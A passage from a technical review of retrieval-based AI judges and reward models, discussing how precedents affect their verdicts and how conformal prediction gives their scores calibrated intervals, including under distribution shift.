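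These reward models learn when an answer should have been a refusal, but they don't abstain from scoring, and they score without retrieving judged cases. A developer could retrieve both kinds of material, using documents to check facts and judged cases to check what people find acceptable.

### Checking a solution step by step

Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, built RetrievalPRM, a judge that reads precedents when checking each step of a maths solution. They designed it to handle the novel prompts (questions unlike those in the training data) and novel responses (steps in an unfamiliar style because a different language model wrote them) described earlier. The system retrieves precedents for both.

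1. **Find similar questions.** The system embeds the new question, compresses the embedding to its most important dimensions, and finds the stored questions with the highest cosine similarity. The closest ones go into the prompt with their solutions, in which every step carries a + (correct) or a − (incorrect).
2. **Find similar steps.** The system gathers the solutions to a larger set of similar questions and picks out the steps most like the one it has to judge. It searches only these solutions because similar steps can mean different things in unrelated problems. The letter p may be a prime number in one and a probability in another.
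3. **Build the prompt.** The model reads the reference questions, the new question, the earlier steps of its solution, the reference steps, and finally the step to judge. The instructions tell it to work out the answer itself if the references don't help.
4. **Compute the score.** The model has to answer + or −. It gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and the system turns the two logits into a probability.

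P(step is correct) = exp(l₊) / (exp(l₊) + exp(l₋))

The score equals the sigmoid of l₊ − l₋, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The calculation doesn't include the distance to the retrieved cases, so the model can score a step at 0.99 even when all of them are irrelevant.

Zhu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for this task and tested it on ProcessBench, where a judge has to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there isn't one. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. The table shows F1 for versions of the model trained and tested with different kinds of retrieval.

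| Dataset | No retrieval | Questions only | Steps only | Both | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 65.6 | 74.9 | 67.5 | 74.6 | 9.0 |
| MATH (basic to university level) | 67.5 | 71.2 | 69.2 | 71.1 | 3.6 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 55.8 | 59.8 | 58.9 | 60.2 | 4.4 |
| Omni-MATH (harder olympiad problems) | 50.9 | 54.4 | 56.3 | 57.3 | 6.4 |
| Average | 59.9 | 65.0 | 63.0 | 65.8 | 5.9 |

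#### Whether retrieval helps most on novel questions

The gain is smallest on MATH, the source of all the problems in the training data, which fits the idea that retrieval helps more on unfamiliar questions. The gain is largest, at 9 points, on GSM8K, which has the easiest problems, but extra data is another likely cause there. The model trained on PRM800K, a set of 800,000 step labels from human annotators. The case library also included Math-Shepherd, a set of 400,000 machine-made labels that covers GSM8K, and the version without retrieval never saw those labels.

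The two olympiad datasets are a better test because neither the training data nor the library covers them. Retrieval added 4.4 and 6.4 points on these datasets, compared with 3.6 on MATH. This suggests that retrieval helps more on novel questions, but the evidence is weak because the differences are small and the library still had more labels than the training set.

Zhu and colleagues argue that their model's advantage grows with difficulty because of retrieval. Its lead over a reward model trained from the same base model on the same 800,000 labels grows from 6.4 points on GSM8K to 13.0 on Omni-MATH. But their version without retrieval shows the same trend, going from 2.6 points behind that reward model on GSM8K to 6.6 points ahead on Omni-MATH. Something else in the training must therefore explain the trend.

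#### Stricter verdicts

The F1 figures also don't show that the judge became stricter with retrieval. On Omni-MATH, using both kinds of retrieval raised accuracy on flawed solutions from 39.7% to 52.8% but lowered accuracy on correct solutions from 71.0% to 62.7%. The other three datasets show the same trade-off. A developer might get part of this effect without retrieval by requiring a higher score before a step passes.

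Retrieving only questions looks better in this respect, since it improved both accuracies on all four datasets. Adding the reference steps made the model stricter. For an overseer who has to deal with false alarms, question retrieval alone may be the better choice, although its average F1 is 0.8 points lower.

None of these figures measures calibration. F1 counts a wrong verdict the same whether the model's confidence was 0.51 or 0.99. Stricter scores could be better or worse calibrated, depending on whether the model was too lenient before.

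### Choosing which cases to show

More precedents don't always help. RetrievalPRM did slightly worse with three reference questions than with fewer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the prompt became too long or that the third question was less relevant. They also acknowledge that their embedding model measures similarity of meaning, which isn't the same as mathematical similarity.

*Relic* chooses examples more directly than by similarity, using their effect on the reward model's score. It uses ordinary reward heads to judge answers in Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, four Indian languages with little preference data. The examples come from related languages with more data, such as Hindi and Bengali. To train its retriever, the method takes an answer with a known label and finds the 25 most similar good examples and the 25 most similar bad ones, which make 625 good-bad pairs. The reward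 model scores the answer with each pair in its context. The retriever learns to rank first the pair that gives the highest score if the answer is good, or the lowest if it is bad.

The table gives the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter reward model on translated safety comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

| Examples in the prompt | Bodo | Santali | Manipuri | Odia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 43.8% | 47.9% | 62.5% |
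| Random | 55.4% | 45.9% | 45.4% | 56.5% |
| Nearest by embedding | 57.5% | 45.8% | 50.9% | 68.3% |
| Chosen by the trained retriever | 64.3% | 67.9% | 62.8% | 77.7% |

Averaged over the four languages, the nearest examples added about 3.5 points and the trained retriever added about 16. A retriever trained only for relevance, with no examples from other languages, averaged 57.8%. Using either the new training criterion or examples from related languages raised this to about 64%, and using both raised it to 68.1%.

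*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) found that ordinary reward heads gained nothing from judged examples in their prompts. This is compatible with the result in *Relic*, because Hong and colleagues drew their examples at random from the right subject, and random examples did little in *Relic* either. A reward head that never trained with judged examples seems to need carefully chosen ones.

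*Relic*'s gains are impressive, but they may not carry over to novel inputs. The languages were unfamiliar to the reward models, but the retriever had trained on 1,000 labelled examples in each of them. A developer facing a new kind of case has no such examples. The system also retrieves examples separately for the two answers in a comparison, so differences between the examples may account for part of the gap between the answers' scores. The evaluation covers accuracy but not calibration.

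### Binding precedents and advisory ones

A developer also has to decide how much authority to give the precedents. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) makes them binding. Its system retrieves 15 past cases, and a person or GPT-4 marks each one as applicable or not. The most common verdict among the applicable cases becomes the decision, and the closest case breaks ties. CaseLaw also takes a vote, but it uses a similarity threshold to choose which cases count.

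Chen and Zhang compared judges given precedents with the same kind of judges given written rules, using moderation decisions from three Reddit communities and toxicity ratings from two groups of people. In four of the five groups, precedents raised accuracy by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points for human judges and by 20.8 to 32.9 points for GPT-4. In the fifth, r/AmItheAsshole, the gains of 3.3 points for human judges and 10.6 points for GPT-4 could easily be due to chance. Chen and Zhang suggest that this forum's moderators tolerate more ambiguity.

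The human participants also gave their own verdicts after reviewing the precedents. In the four groups where binding precedents helped, these free verdicts were not significantly better than rule-based verdicts. People had found the right precedents but had not followed them closely enough. But on r/AmItheAsshole, free verdicts beat rule-based verdicts by 20 points.

The human results come from small samples, with ten comments from r/Coronavirus and twenty from r/Games. GPT-4 never gave a free verdict, because 15 precedents didn't fit in its prompt, so the experiment can't show whether language models also need binding precedents. GPT-4 also received the outcome of each past case before judging whether the case was relevant, so a model inclined to remove a comment could mark past removals as relevant and past approvals as irrelevant. Hiding the outcomes until after the selection would prevent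 this.

Precedents can also be purely advisory. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) used them this way in *PrivacyAlign* to judge messages that AI agents write on a user's behalf, which can leak private details or omit information the recipient needs. They had 599 people provide 3,516 annotations of paired messages. When a judging model evaluates a new message for the same task, it sees two earlier messages and each annotator's labels and reasons. When the model compares new messages during training, its prompt describes the annotations as guidance that may contain mistakes.

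To measure the effect, Tamber and colleagues carefully labelled 60 messages and compared four judging models' labels with their own. They scored agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match.

| What the judge saw | Kappa for leaks | Kappa for omissions |
|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Annotations of the other message only | 0.54 | 0.37 |
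| Annotations of both messages | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Majority vote of the annotators, without a model | 0.62 | 0.39 |

The second row is the fairest test, because in the third the judge has seen people's labels for the message it is judging. The improvement in the second row comes from a precedent, though the estimate is imprecise with only 60 messages. The precedent also concerns the same task, so the experiment doesn't test whether precedents help on novel prompts.

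Tamber and colleagues also compared this judge with a reward model trained on the annotations, using each to train three small language models. All three wrote more messages with neither leaks nor omissions when trained with the judge than with the reward model. For Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, the share of such messages rose from 19.1% to 26.1% with the reward model and to 32.6% with the judge. But the reward model was trained on less information, since it never used the omission labels or the written reasons.

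### Confidence

A judging model bases its probability on the whole prompt, so the probability may not move toward 0.5 when the precedents are distant. A developer could move it explicitly by mixing it with 0.5, using the pseudo-case weights from the previous section. With distant precedents, a probability of 0.95 would then fall to 0.52. That is too cautious for a model that judges well without precedents, so the developer would need to test how large the adjustment should be.

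Hong and colleagues built a reward model that gives an explicit measure of its own uncertainty. It reads a set of judged comparisons, called demonstrations, and then gives each new answer two numbers, a quality score q and an evidence score s. For answers A and B, it computes

μ = sigmoid(q(A) − q(B)) and τ = softplus(s(A)) + softplus(s(B)) + 1, where softplus(x) = log(1 + exp(x))

The model represents the chance that people prefer A with a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. The distribution has mean μ and gets narrower as τ increases. Its standard deviation is sqrt(μ(1 − μ) / (τ + 1)). With μ = 0.8, this is 0.18 when τ is 4 and 0.06 when τ is 49. An overseer could in principle read a small τ as a sign of too little evidence.

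During training, a penalty pushes the distribution towards a flat one, and it weakens as the number of demonstrations grows. With Hong and colleagues' setting, the loss on a single training comparison is lowest at a confidence of 0.92 with one demonstration and 0.994 with 16. The strength of the penalty depends on the number of demonstrations and not on whether they resemble the new case. For calibration on novel inputs, it should depend on resemblance instead of number, because 16 irrelevant precedents are no better than none.

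Hong and colleagues report an ECE that falls from 0.099 with eight demonstrations to 0.076 with 64, but their ECE differs from the one defined earlier. They reversed the labels on some share of the demonstrations and measured how closely the share of verdicts following the reversed preference matched it. If 30% of the labels were reversed, ideally 30% of the verdicts would follow the reversed preference. A model could do this perfectly while giving every verdict 99% confidence. If the reversed labels represent a minority view, an overseer would want the model to have 70% confidence in the majority view on each comparison, rather than side with the minority 30% of the time.

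On RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 60.5% with one demonstration to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary trained reward head scored 70.2% without any demonstrations. So the demonstrations mainly make the model adjustable and don't make it more accurate than a trained reward head.

Agreement between judges can also be a misleading measure of confidence. In *PrivacyAlign*, showing four judging models the same annotations raised the average kappa between them from 0.47 to 0.71 for leaks. But judges that read the same precedents can agree because they copied the same mistake, so a developer who treats agreement as confidence could end up with an overconfident system. In *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, You, Cai and colleagues (2026) likewise caution that agreement between evaluators doesn't by itself establish calibrated confidence.

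The main results for RetrievalPRM, *Relic*, Case Law Grounding and *PrivacyAlign* are accuracy, F1 or agreement scores. They show that precedents can improve a judging model's verdicts, but these experiments don't test whether precedents make its confidence better calibrated.

### How precedents mislead a model

**Irrelevant cases can anchor the verdict.** On one dataset in *Relic*, adding the nearest examples cut the larger reward model's accuracy in Santali from 61.0% to 54.7%. This failure is most likely on novel inputs, where a developer most wants help and even the closest case may be irrelevant. RetrievalPRM's instruction to disregard unhelpful references is one precaution. A similarity threshold like CaseLaw's is a stronger one because it withholds dissimilar cases from the model entirely.

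**The order of the precedents in the prompt can affect the verdict**, because a language model reads them in sequence. A weighted average of neighbours is the same in any order. *Relic* puts the most similar example last, next to the new case. Tamber and colleagues had their judge compare each pair of messages in both orders and averaged the scores, because judging models can favour an answer for its position. Each extra order requires another run of the model, and eight precedents have 40,320 possible orders, so a developer can try only a few. If a verdict scores 0.9 with one order and 0.4 with another, the average of 0.65 is a better measure of confidence than either score, and the gap is a warning that the verdict may be unreliable.

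The choice of precedents can matter even more than their order. Hong and colleagues' model averaged 48.2% on RM-Bench's chat questions when given one random demonstration, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points across four runs. With 64 demonstrations, it averaged 70.1%, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points.

**Models can copy bad labels.** When Hong and colleagues reversed the labels so that the demonstrations favoured harmful or dishonest answers, their model followed the reversed preference up to 89% of the time. This is useful if a policy has changed but dangerous if the labels are wrong. Bad labels may harm strong judges the most. In *PrivacyAlign*, GPT-5.5's kappa for leaks was 0.59 without annotations and 0.67 when it saw annotations of the other message. It fell back to 0.59 when it also saw annotations of the message it was judging. The annotators' majority vote scored 0.62,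 so GPT-5.5 may have changed correct verdicts to agree with them. The test used only 60 messages, so this could be noise.

**Models can also fail to use retrieved text.** Before training, the Ministral model in Franzone and colleagues' study had the relevant American housing statutes in its prompt but preferred "Yes" almost every time. Its accuracy was 100% on questions where the correct answer was "Yes" and 0.3% on those where it was "No". After training, its accuracy was 60.7% and 74.2%, respectively.

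A model that doesn't follow retrieved precedents would be a particular problem if developers plan to update it by editing its library. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Class-RAG*, describe a content classifier from Meta that retrieves examples from an editable library. They say its main advantage is semantic hotfixing, which means that a developer who discovers a new kind of harmful request can add examples of it and change the classifier's behaviour immediately, without retraining. They report that Class-RAG outperforms a fine-tuned model at classification, is more robust to adversarial attacks, and improves as the library grows. But in Lu and colleagues' test of a policy change, Class-RAG seems to have kept giving its old answers. If its library had the new labels, which is unclear, the classifier wasn't following them. Before relying on a hotfix, a developer should therefore change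 some labels and check that the verdicts change.

Mistakes can also spread if a judging model stores its own work. A survey by You and colleagues covers judges that act as agents, gathering evidence with tools and keeping notes. It reports that tests of the memory in one early system suggested that it helped little and might spread errors. That memory held material from the case in progress, so the finding doesn't apply directly to precedents judged by people, but it does apply to a library that saves the model's own verdicts. There, one wrong verdict becomes a precedent for the next similar case, which adds another wrong precedent, until the library is like the earlier example with ten copies of one mistake. Few of the surveyed judges reuse experience across cases, so there is little evidence on how quickly this happens. The simplest safeguard is to keep a model's verdicts out of the library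 until a person has confirmed them.

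## Adding prediction intervals with a coverage guarantee

When a judge scores an answer 7 out of 10, an overseer can't tell from the score alone whether people might have given it a 4. Conformal prediction turns the score into an interval, such as 5.6 to 8.4, based on how far the judge's past scores were from human ratings. It works with any of the scorers described so far. Under one assumption about the data, the intervals contain the human rating at a rate the developer chooses.

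### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction, the usual version of conformal prediction, measures errors on judged cases that were not used to build the scorer. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the algorithm.

1. Fit the scorer, or build its case library, with one set of judged cases.
2. Score n other judged cases, called calibration cases, and record each error, |human rating − score|.
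3. Sort the errors and take the kth smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up and α is the share of misses the developer will accept.
4. For a new case, report the score plus or minus that error.

Suppose there are 99 calibration errors and the target coverage is 90%. Then k is 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 1.4 points, a new score of 7.0 becomes an interval from 5.6 to 8.4.

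For a 90% target, the method needs only nine calibration cases. With nine, k is 9 and the margin is the largest error. With eight, k is still 9, but there is no ninth error, so the interval has to cover the whole scale.

If a retrieval-based judge's calibration cases are also in its case library, each one retrieves itself at distance zero and the measured errors are far too small. Near-copies cause almost the same problem, so a seed case and its generated variations should all go in either the library or the calibration set. Editing the library also changes the scorer, so the developer has to rescore the calibration cases after each edit, which takes some computation but no new human labels.

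The algorithm also assumes that scores and ratings use the same scale. A reward head trained on comparisons has an arbitrary zero point, so the developer must first convert its scores to ratings, using judged cases outside the calibration set.

### Why the guarantee holds

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) gives a short version of the proof. The proof ranks the 99 calibration errors and the new case's unknown error from smallest to largest, assuming no ties. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

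If the new error ranks 90th or lower, at most 89 calibration errors are smaller, so it is below the 90th smallest calibration error, 1.4, and the human rating is inside the interval. If it ranks 91st or higher, at least 90 calibration errors are smaller, and the rating is outside. So the interval contains the rating with a probability of exactly 90%. For other values of n, rounding k up can raise this probability by at most 1/(n + 1).

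The proof doesn't require the scorer to be any good. A terrible scorer has large calibration errors and therefore gets wide intervals.

The coverage guarantee needs exchangeability only for the claim that every rank is equally likely. That claim fails for novel inputs. If the calibration cases are all about cooking and the scorer is worse at judging maritime law, its error on a maritime law question is more likely to rank near the top.

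The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With one particular set of 99 cases, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, and with 999 cases by about 1 point.

### Average coverage and novel cases

Prediction intervals can meet the coverage guarantee overall and still do poorly on novel inputs. Suppose 90% of cases are familiar and 10% are novel, both in the calibration set and in later use. If the intervals contain the rating for 95% of familiar cases but only 45% of novel ones, overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, which satisfies a 90% guarantee.

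This average is called marginal coverage. Conditional coverage would require 90% for each kind of input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Intervals with 95% marginal coverage could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right for enough older patients to keep the average at 95%.

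The basic algorithm makes such gaps likely because it uses the same margin of plus or minus 1.4 for every question, whether the question is about soup or salvage rights.

No method can guarantee conditional coverage at every exact input, for every possible data distribution, and still produce useful intervals. When inputs vary continuously, intervals with this guarantee must have infinite expected length at almost every input, a result Barber and colleagues restate from earlier work. The calibration data almost never contain the exact input in question, so we can't rule out that ratings behave differently there.

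A weaker goal is 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the cases. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99% coverage overall. Misses are then at most 1% of all cases, so even if they all fell in one group that makes up a tenth of the cases, that group would still have 90% coverage. With 99 calibration cases, the developer would have to use the largest error instead of the 90th smallest. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better than this approach if it has to guarantee 90% coverage in every possible group of that size.

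Protecting groups that the developer names in advance is much easier. For example, a developer could calibrate separately on each band of the distance-band test, so that near cases might get a margin of 1.2 and far cases a margin of 4. This requires labels for the far cases. If a tenth of traffic is far, the developer needs about 990 randomly chosen cases to get 99 far ones. The developer can't calibrate this way for a kind of input that nobody has judged yet, because it has no labels.

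### Four repairs

#### Conformalised quantile regression

This method trains a model to predict a range for the human rating, such as its 5th and 95th percentiles, and then corrects the range. The error for a calibration case is

max(low end − rating, rating − high end)

The error is positive if the rating is outside the predicted range and negative if it is inside. The developer takes the kth smallest error as before and extends both ends of each new range by that amount. If that error is 0.3, a clear case with a predicted range of 6.5 to 7.5 gets an interval from 6.2 to 7.8, and a disputed case with a range of 3 to 9 gets one from 2.7 to 9.3.

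The marginal guarantee still holds, and the interval widths now vary by case. However, the quantile model needs its own training data, and on novel inputs it extrapolates and can predict a range that is far too narrow. It is better suited to showing where raters disagree than where the scorer lacks data. Like this method, the reward model in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) builds conformal intervals from predicted quantiles and depends on exchangeability for its coverage.

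#### Weighting for a known shift

Suppose 10 of 100 calibration cases are novel, but novel cases make up half of the new traffic. If people would still judge each case as they did before, the developer can correct for this change in mix by weighting each calibration error. The weight is the share of new traffic made up of that kind of case, divided by its share of the calibration set. Novel cases get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and familiar ones get 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. To find the margin, the developer adds up the weights in order from the smallest error to the largest, and takes the error at which the sum reaches 90% of the total weight. The total includes the new case's own weight, which is assigned to an infinite error because the case's true error is unknown.

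Weighting reduces the amount of information in the calibration set. A common measure of the effective number of cases is (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). By this measure, the 100 cases here carry about as much information as 36 equally weighted ones.

If the calibration set has only two novel cases, the method gives a novel case an interval that is valid but too wide to help an overseer. Each novel case has a weight of 25, and the 100 calibration cases have a total weight of 100. A new novel case adds another 25, which is 20% of the new total of 125. The calibration errors together account for only 80% of the weight, which is below the target coverage, so the margin is infinite and the interval covers the whole scale.

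In practice, developers have to estimate the weights. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, embed the old and new prompts and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives a prompt an 80% chance of being new, the prompt's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. To avoid infinite margins, Lin, Li and colleagues replace the new case's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set, but this loses the exact guarantee.

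They tested this on multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. For several of the 16 language models, ordinary conformal prediction missed its 90% target on more than half of the pairs. Weighting raised the median coverage for every model, helped most where coverage had been worst, and made the prediction sets only modestly larger.

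This is encouraging because the method needs no labels from the new subject. But it does need a batch of new prompts, and it corrects only for changes in the prompts. A reward model would also need to correct for novel responses.

#### Updating from later labels

If people keep labelling some cases after deployment, the developer can adjust the intervals as the labels arrive. A rule that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021 changes the accepted miss rate α after each labelled case:

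new α = old α + γ × (target miss rate − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the last interval missed the rating and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the step size. With a target miss rate of 10% and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers α by 0.009, which widens later intervals, and each hit raises it by 0.001. Nine hits cancel one miss, so α is stable only when about one interval in ten misses. Over a long enough run, this gives 90% coverage even if the data aren't exchangeable.

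The rule needs a steady supply of human labels, and it widens the intervals only after some have already missed. The long-run rate is also still an average. In the earlier example with 95% coverage on familiar cases and 45% on novel ones, the overall miss rate is exactly 10%, so the rule would have nothing to correct.

#### Localised calibration

Localised calibration in conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration cases close to the new one, using the same kind of distance weights as a nearest-neighbour score. A retrieval-based judge can then compute the score from its neighbours' labels and the margin around it from the errors on nearby calibration cases.

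Suppose there are five calibration cases, and two new cases, A and B, are close to different ones.

| Calibration error | Weight for A | Weight for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 2.0 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| 3.0 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

For A, the running total of the weights passes 90% at an error of 1.0, so the margin is 1.0. For B, the total is only 60% at an error of 2.0, so the margin is 3.0. B's interval is three times as wide because B is in an area where the scorer has made large errors.

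However, the weights in each column add up to 1 however far away the calibration cases are. The same flaw made the nearest-neighbour score overconfident on distant cases. The remedy is similar to the pseudo-case, and counts the new case itself with a weight of 1 and an infinite error. With a 90% target, the interval then covers the whole scale unless the calibration cases have a total weight of at least 9. If the weights are exp(−d/0.2), that takes 15 calibration cases at a distance of 0.1, or about 810 at a distance of 0.9. Novel inputs would therefore get wide intervals automatically.

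The price is that nearby calibration cases are scarce, and the simple rank proof no longer applies because the weights depend on the new case. For their own weighting method, Lin and colleagues show that coverage falls short of the target by at most

2L × (weighted average distance from the calibration cases to the new case)

where L limits how quickly the distribution of errors can change with distance. This works well if similar texts produce similar errors. It fails for the proof with one sign flipped, where a scorer can be right about one version and badly wrong about the other although their embeddings almost coincide. L is then so large that the limit is meaningless.

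### How wide the intervals are in practice

In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested nine conformal methods on judging models. The judges rated 1,600 news summaries and 1,400 dialogue summaries for consistency, coherence, fluency and relevance. They also rated the overall quality of reasoning on four smaller datasets of about 200 examples each. The researchers used half of each dataset for calibration and half for testing, and averaged the results over 30 random splits.

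The table shows the average width of the intervals, with coverage in brackets, when GPT-4o mini was the judge. Ratings run from 1 to 5, so the greatest possible width is 4. The last column shows results for R2CCP, which uses a small neural network to predict how likely each part of the scale is and keeps the likely parts.

| Task | Quantile regression | Localised | R2CCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries: consistency | 1.15 (94.2%) | 1.01 (92.4%) | 0.69 (90.9%) |
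| News summaries: coherence | 2.87 (93.2%) | 2.73 (89.8%) | 2.62 (89.6%) |
| News summaries: fluency | 1.44 (92.9%) | 1.11 (90.6%) | 0.92 (89.4%) |
| News summaries: relevance | 2.09 (90.9%) | 2.02 (89.6%) | 1.97 (89.7%) |
| CosmosQA (everyday reading) | 3.53 (95.3%) | 3.10 (84.0%) | 2.96 (85.9%) |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 3.82 (96.7%) | 2.49 (83.1%) | 2.43 (84.7%) |
| e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 3.04 (96.6%) | 2.17 (86.2%) | 1.75 (84.0%) |
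| GSM8K (school maths) | 3.53 (95.7%) | 3.08 (89.6%) | 2.15 (85.1%) |

The intervals for consistency and fluency are narrow enough to be useful, but those for coherence span about two thirds of the scale. On the reasoning tasks, quantile regression reaches its target coverage only with intervals that span most of the scale, and the methods with narrower intervals miss their target. Newer judges would probably produce narrower intervals.

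#### Why some intervals fell short

Sheng and colleagues suggest that the reasoning datasets may be too small for good calibration. That can't be the whole explanation, because the guarantee holds with 100 calibration cases and random splits make the cases exchangeable. Averaging over 30 splits also reduces the chance error to only about one point. Some of the methods must therefore depart from the algorithm above. For example, they may fit a model and measure its errors on the same cases. The formula for the localised method also leaves out the new case's weight. A developer should check coverage on held-out cases even when a method has a proof of coverage.

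Rounding the ends of each interval to possible ratings raised the localised method's coverage on e-SNLI from 86.0% to 95.5% with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, without changing the average width. Many of the missed ratings had been just outside the interval.

The localised method also didn't measure novelty in this study. Its input was the judge's raw scores for the five possible ratings, so two cases counted as close if the judge gave those ratings similar scores, even if the texts had nothing in common. Nobody has yet shown how well the method works with distances between the texts themselves, which a retrieval-based judge would need.

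#### Comparison with human raters

Sheng and colleagues also put this kind of interval around one person's rating, treating the average of three people's ratings as the true value. On news summaries, these intervals were 0.67 wide for consistency, 2.00 for coherence, 1.33 for fluency and 2.00 for relevance. R2CCP's intervals around GPT-4o mini's ratings, from a single split, were 0.62, 2.65, 1.14 and 2.08. The judge is about as informative as one human rater, except on coherence, where the person's interval is clearly narrower. The comparison favours the person because their own rating is part of the average. Still, much of the width seems to come from disagreement among people, which more precedents wouldn't remove.

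#### Midpoints

The midpoint of an interval can also replace the judge's raw score. For GPT-4o mini's fluency ratings, this cut the mean squared error from 3.91 to 0.44. Ranking improved much less. On coherence, using the midpoint raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.45 to 0.51, but an average of the possible ratings weighted by the judge's probabilities also reached 0.51. On consistency, using the midpoint lowered the correlation from 0.48 to 0.46.

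Midpoints therefore mainly correct for differences in how the judge and people use the scale. The comparison with raw scores is also unfair, because the conformal method was fitted to half of the human ratings. A simple offset fitted to the same ratings, like the one PEBS uses for harsh raters, might have removed much of the error too.

#### When width says little about the case

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) used the basic algorithm with four judges and 240 of the news summaries. Coverage was above the 90% target for every judge and criterion. But the average prediction set contained between 2.8 and 5.0 of the five possible ratings, and the sets for fluency nearly always contained all five.

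Gupta and Kumar recommend using the size of the set to judge how far to trust each verdict. Across all their results, larger sets tended to come with larger errors (correlation 0.58). But within individual criteria, the correlation was 0.34 for consistency, about 0.15 for coherence and fluency, and zero for relevance.

The basic algorithm should produce this, because its margin is the same for every case. With a margin of 2, a score of 3 gives a set of all five ratings, while a score of 5 gives only 3, 4 and 5. The second set is smaller just because the scale ends at 5. Gupta and Kumar also found that different judges often had wide sets for the same documents, and concluded that those documents were harder to judge. This agreement may only mean that the judges gave those documents similar scores.

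### Combining several judges

*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) extends Sheng and colleagues' approach to several judges. The method computes a conformal interval for each judge, then averages the lower ends and the upper ends separately, giving more weight to judges that have agreed with the others in the past. Averaging loses the coverage guarantee, so a second calibration step measures how far human ratings fall outside the averaged intervals and widens all of them by the same amount.

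The second step is sound if the weights are fixed beforehand and the cases are exchangeable. But the averaging hides disagreement between judges. Suppose two judges each give an interval from 1 to 2 and a third gives one from 4 to 5. With equal weights, the average interval runs from 2 to 3. It is as narrow as each judge's interval, yet it contains almost no values that any judge considered plausible. An overseer would want a wide interval here, or at least a warning.

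The reported results don't show what the second step adds. It should bring coverage to at least 90% everywhere, but combined coverage on CosmosQA with one method (CHR) was 74.0%, close to the 74.1% average of the three judges on their own (73.1%, 76.5% and 72.7%). The other combined results are also close to the three judges' averages. The single-judge figures match Sheng and colleagues' to the last digit, even though Liu describes a different split with fewer cases for calibrating each judge. These figures don't seem to test the method, and they don't include any inputs from outside the calibration data.

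### Coverage after a shift

Sheng and colleagues ran a small test of what happens when the inputs change. They calibrated on news summaries and tested on dialogue summaries, then did the reverse. The table gives the range of coverage across the three judges, before rounding.

| Criterion | News to dialogue | Dialogue to news |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 18% to 24% | 38% to 67% |
| Coherence | 72% to 93% | 48% to 57% |
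| Fluency | 47% to 79% | 27% to 54% |
| Relevance | 82% to 87% | 78% to 83% |

Only one of the 24 results reached the 90% target. Rounding increased that to six, but consistency from news to dialogue still had only about 31% coverage. This is sobering because the two tasks are fairly similar and the judges and criteria were the same. The interval widths did not indicate the poor coverage either. The intervals for consistency on dialogue averaged under 0.6 points wide, among the narrowest in the study, and missed about four ratings in five.

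Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *CS-WCP*, tested shifts on a larger scale and tried to correct for them. They used eight judges and seven kinds of task, and predicted a yes-or-no label for correctness. A prediction set could therefore contain one label or both, and a set with both gives no verdict. Their method sorts inputs into groups and uses unlabelled samples to estimate how common each group is in the old and new data. The weights based on these estimates are uncertain, so the method keeps every label that any plausible set of weights would allow.

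With a 90% coverage target, ordinary conformal prediction averaged 88.2% coverage across 336 shifts from one task to another and fell below the target in 128 of them. The new method averaged 96.2% and fell below the target in 48. But its prediction sets were larger, with an average of 1.87 of the two possible labels, compared with 1.61 for the ordinary method. A simpler weighting method with a stricter target did about as well, with 97.0% coverage and an average of 1.89 labels.

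A rule that ignores the input and includes each of the two labels with probability 96.2% has 96.2% coverage and an average of 1.92 labels per set. The new method's average of 1.87 is only slightly better. It maintains coverage mostly by returning both labels, which gives no verdict.

Shihab and Afrin also prove a limit that applies to any method without labels from the new task. If people's judgments of the new cases could differ in any way from their judgments of the old cases, a set with guaranteed 90% coverage must contain at least 1.8 of the two labels on average, which the random rule already achieves. To do better, a developer needs either labels for the new kind of case or a good reason to believe that people will judge it as they judged its nearest precedents.

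## Deciding when to withhold a verdict and ask a person

An interval that spans the whole scale amounts to no verdict. A developer can make the choice to withhold a verdict explicit by setting a confidence threshold. The system issues the verdict if the judge's confidence reaches the threshold and otherwise sends the case to a person.

### What a threshold trades

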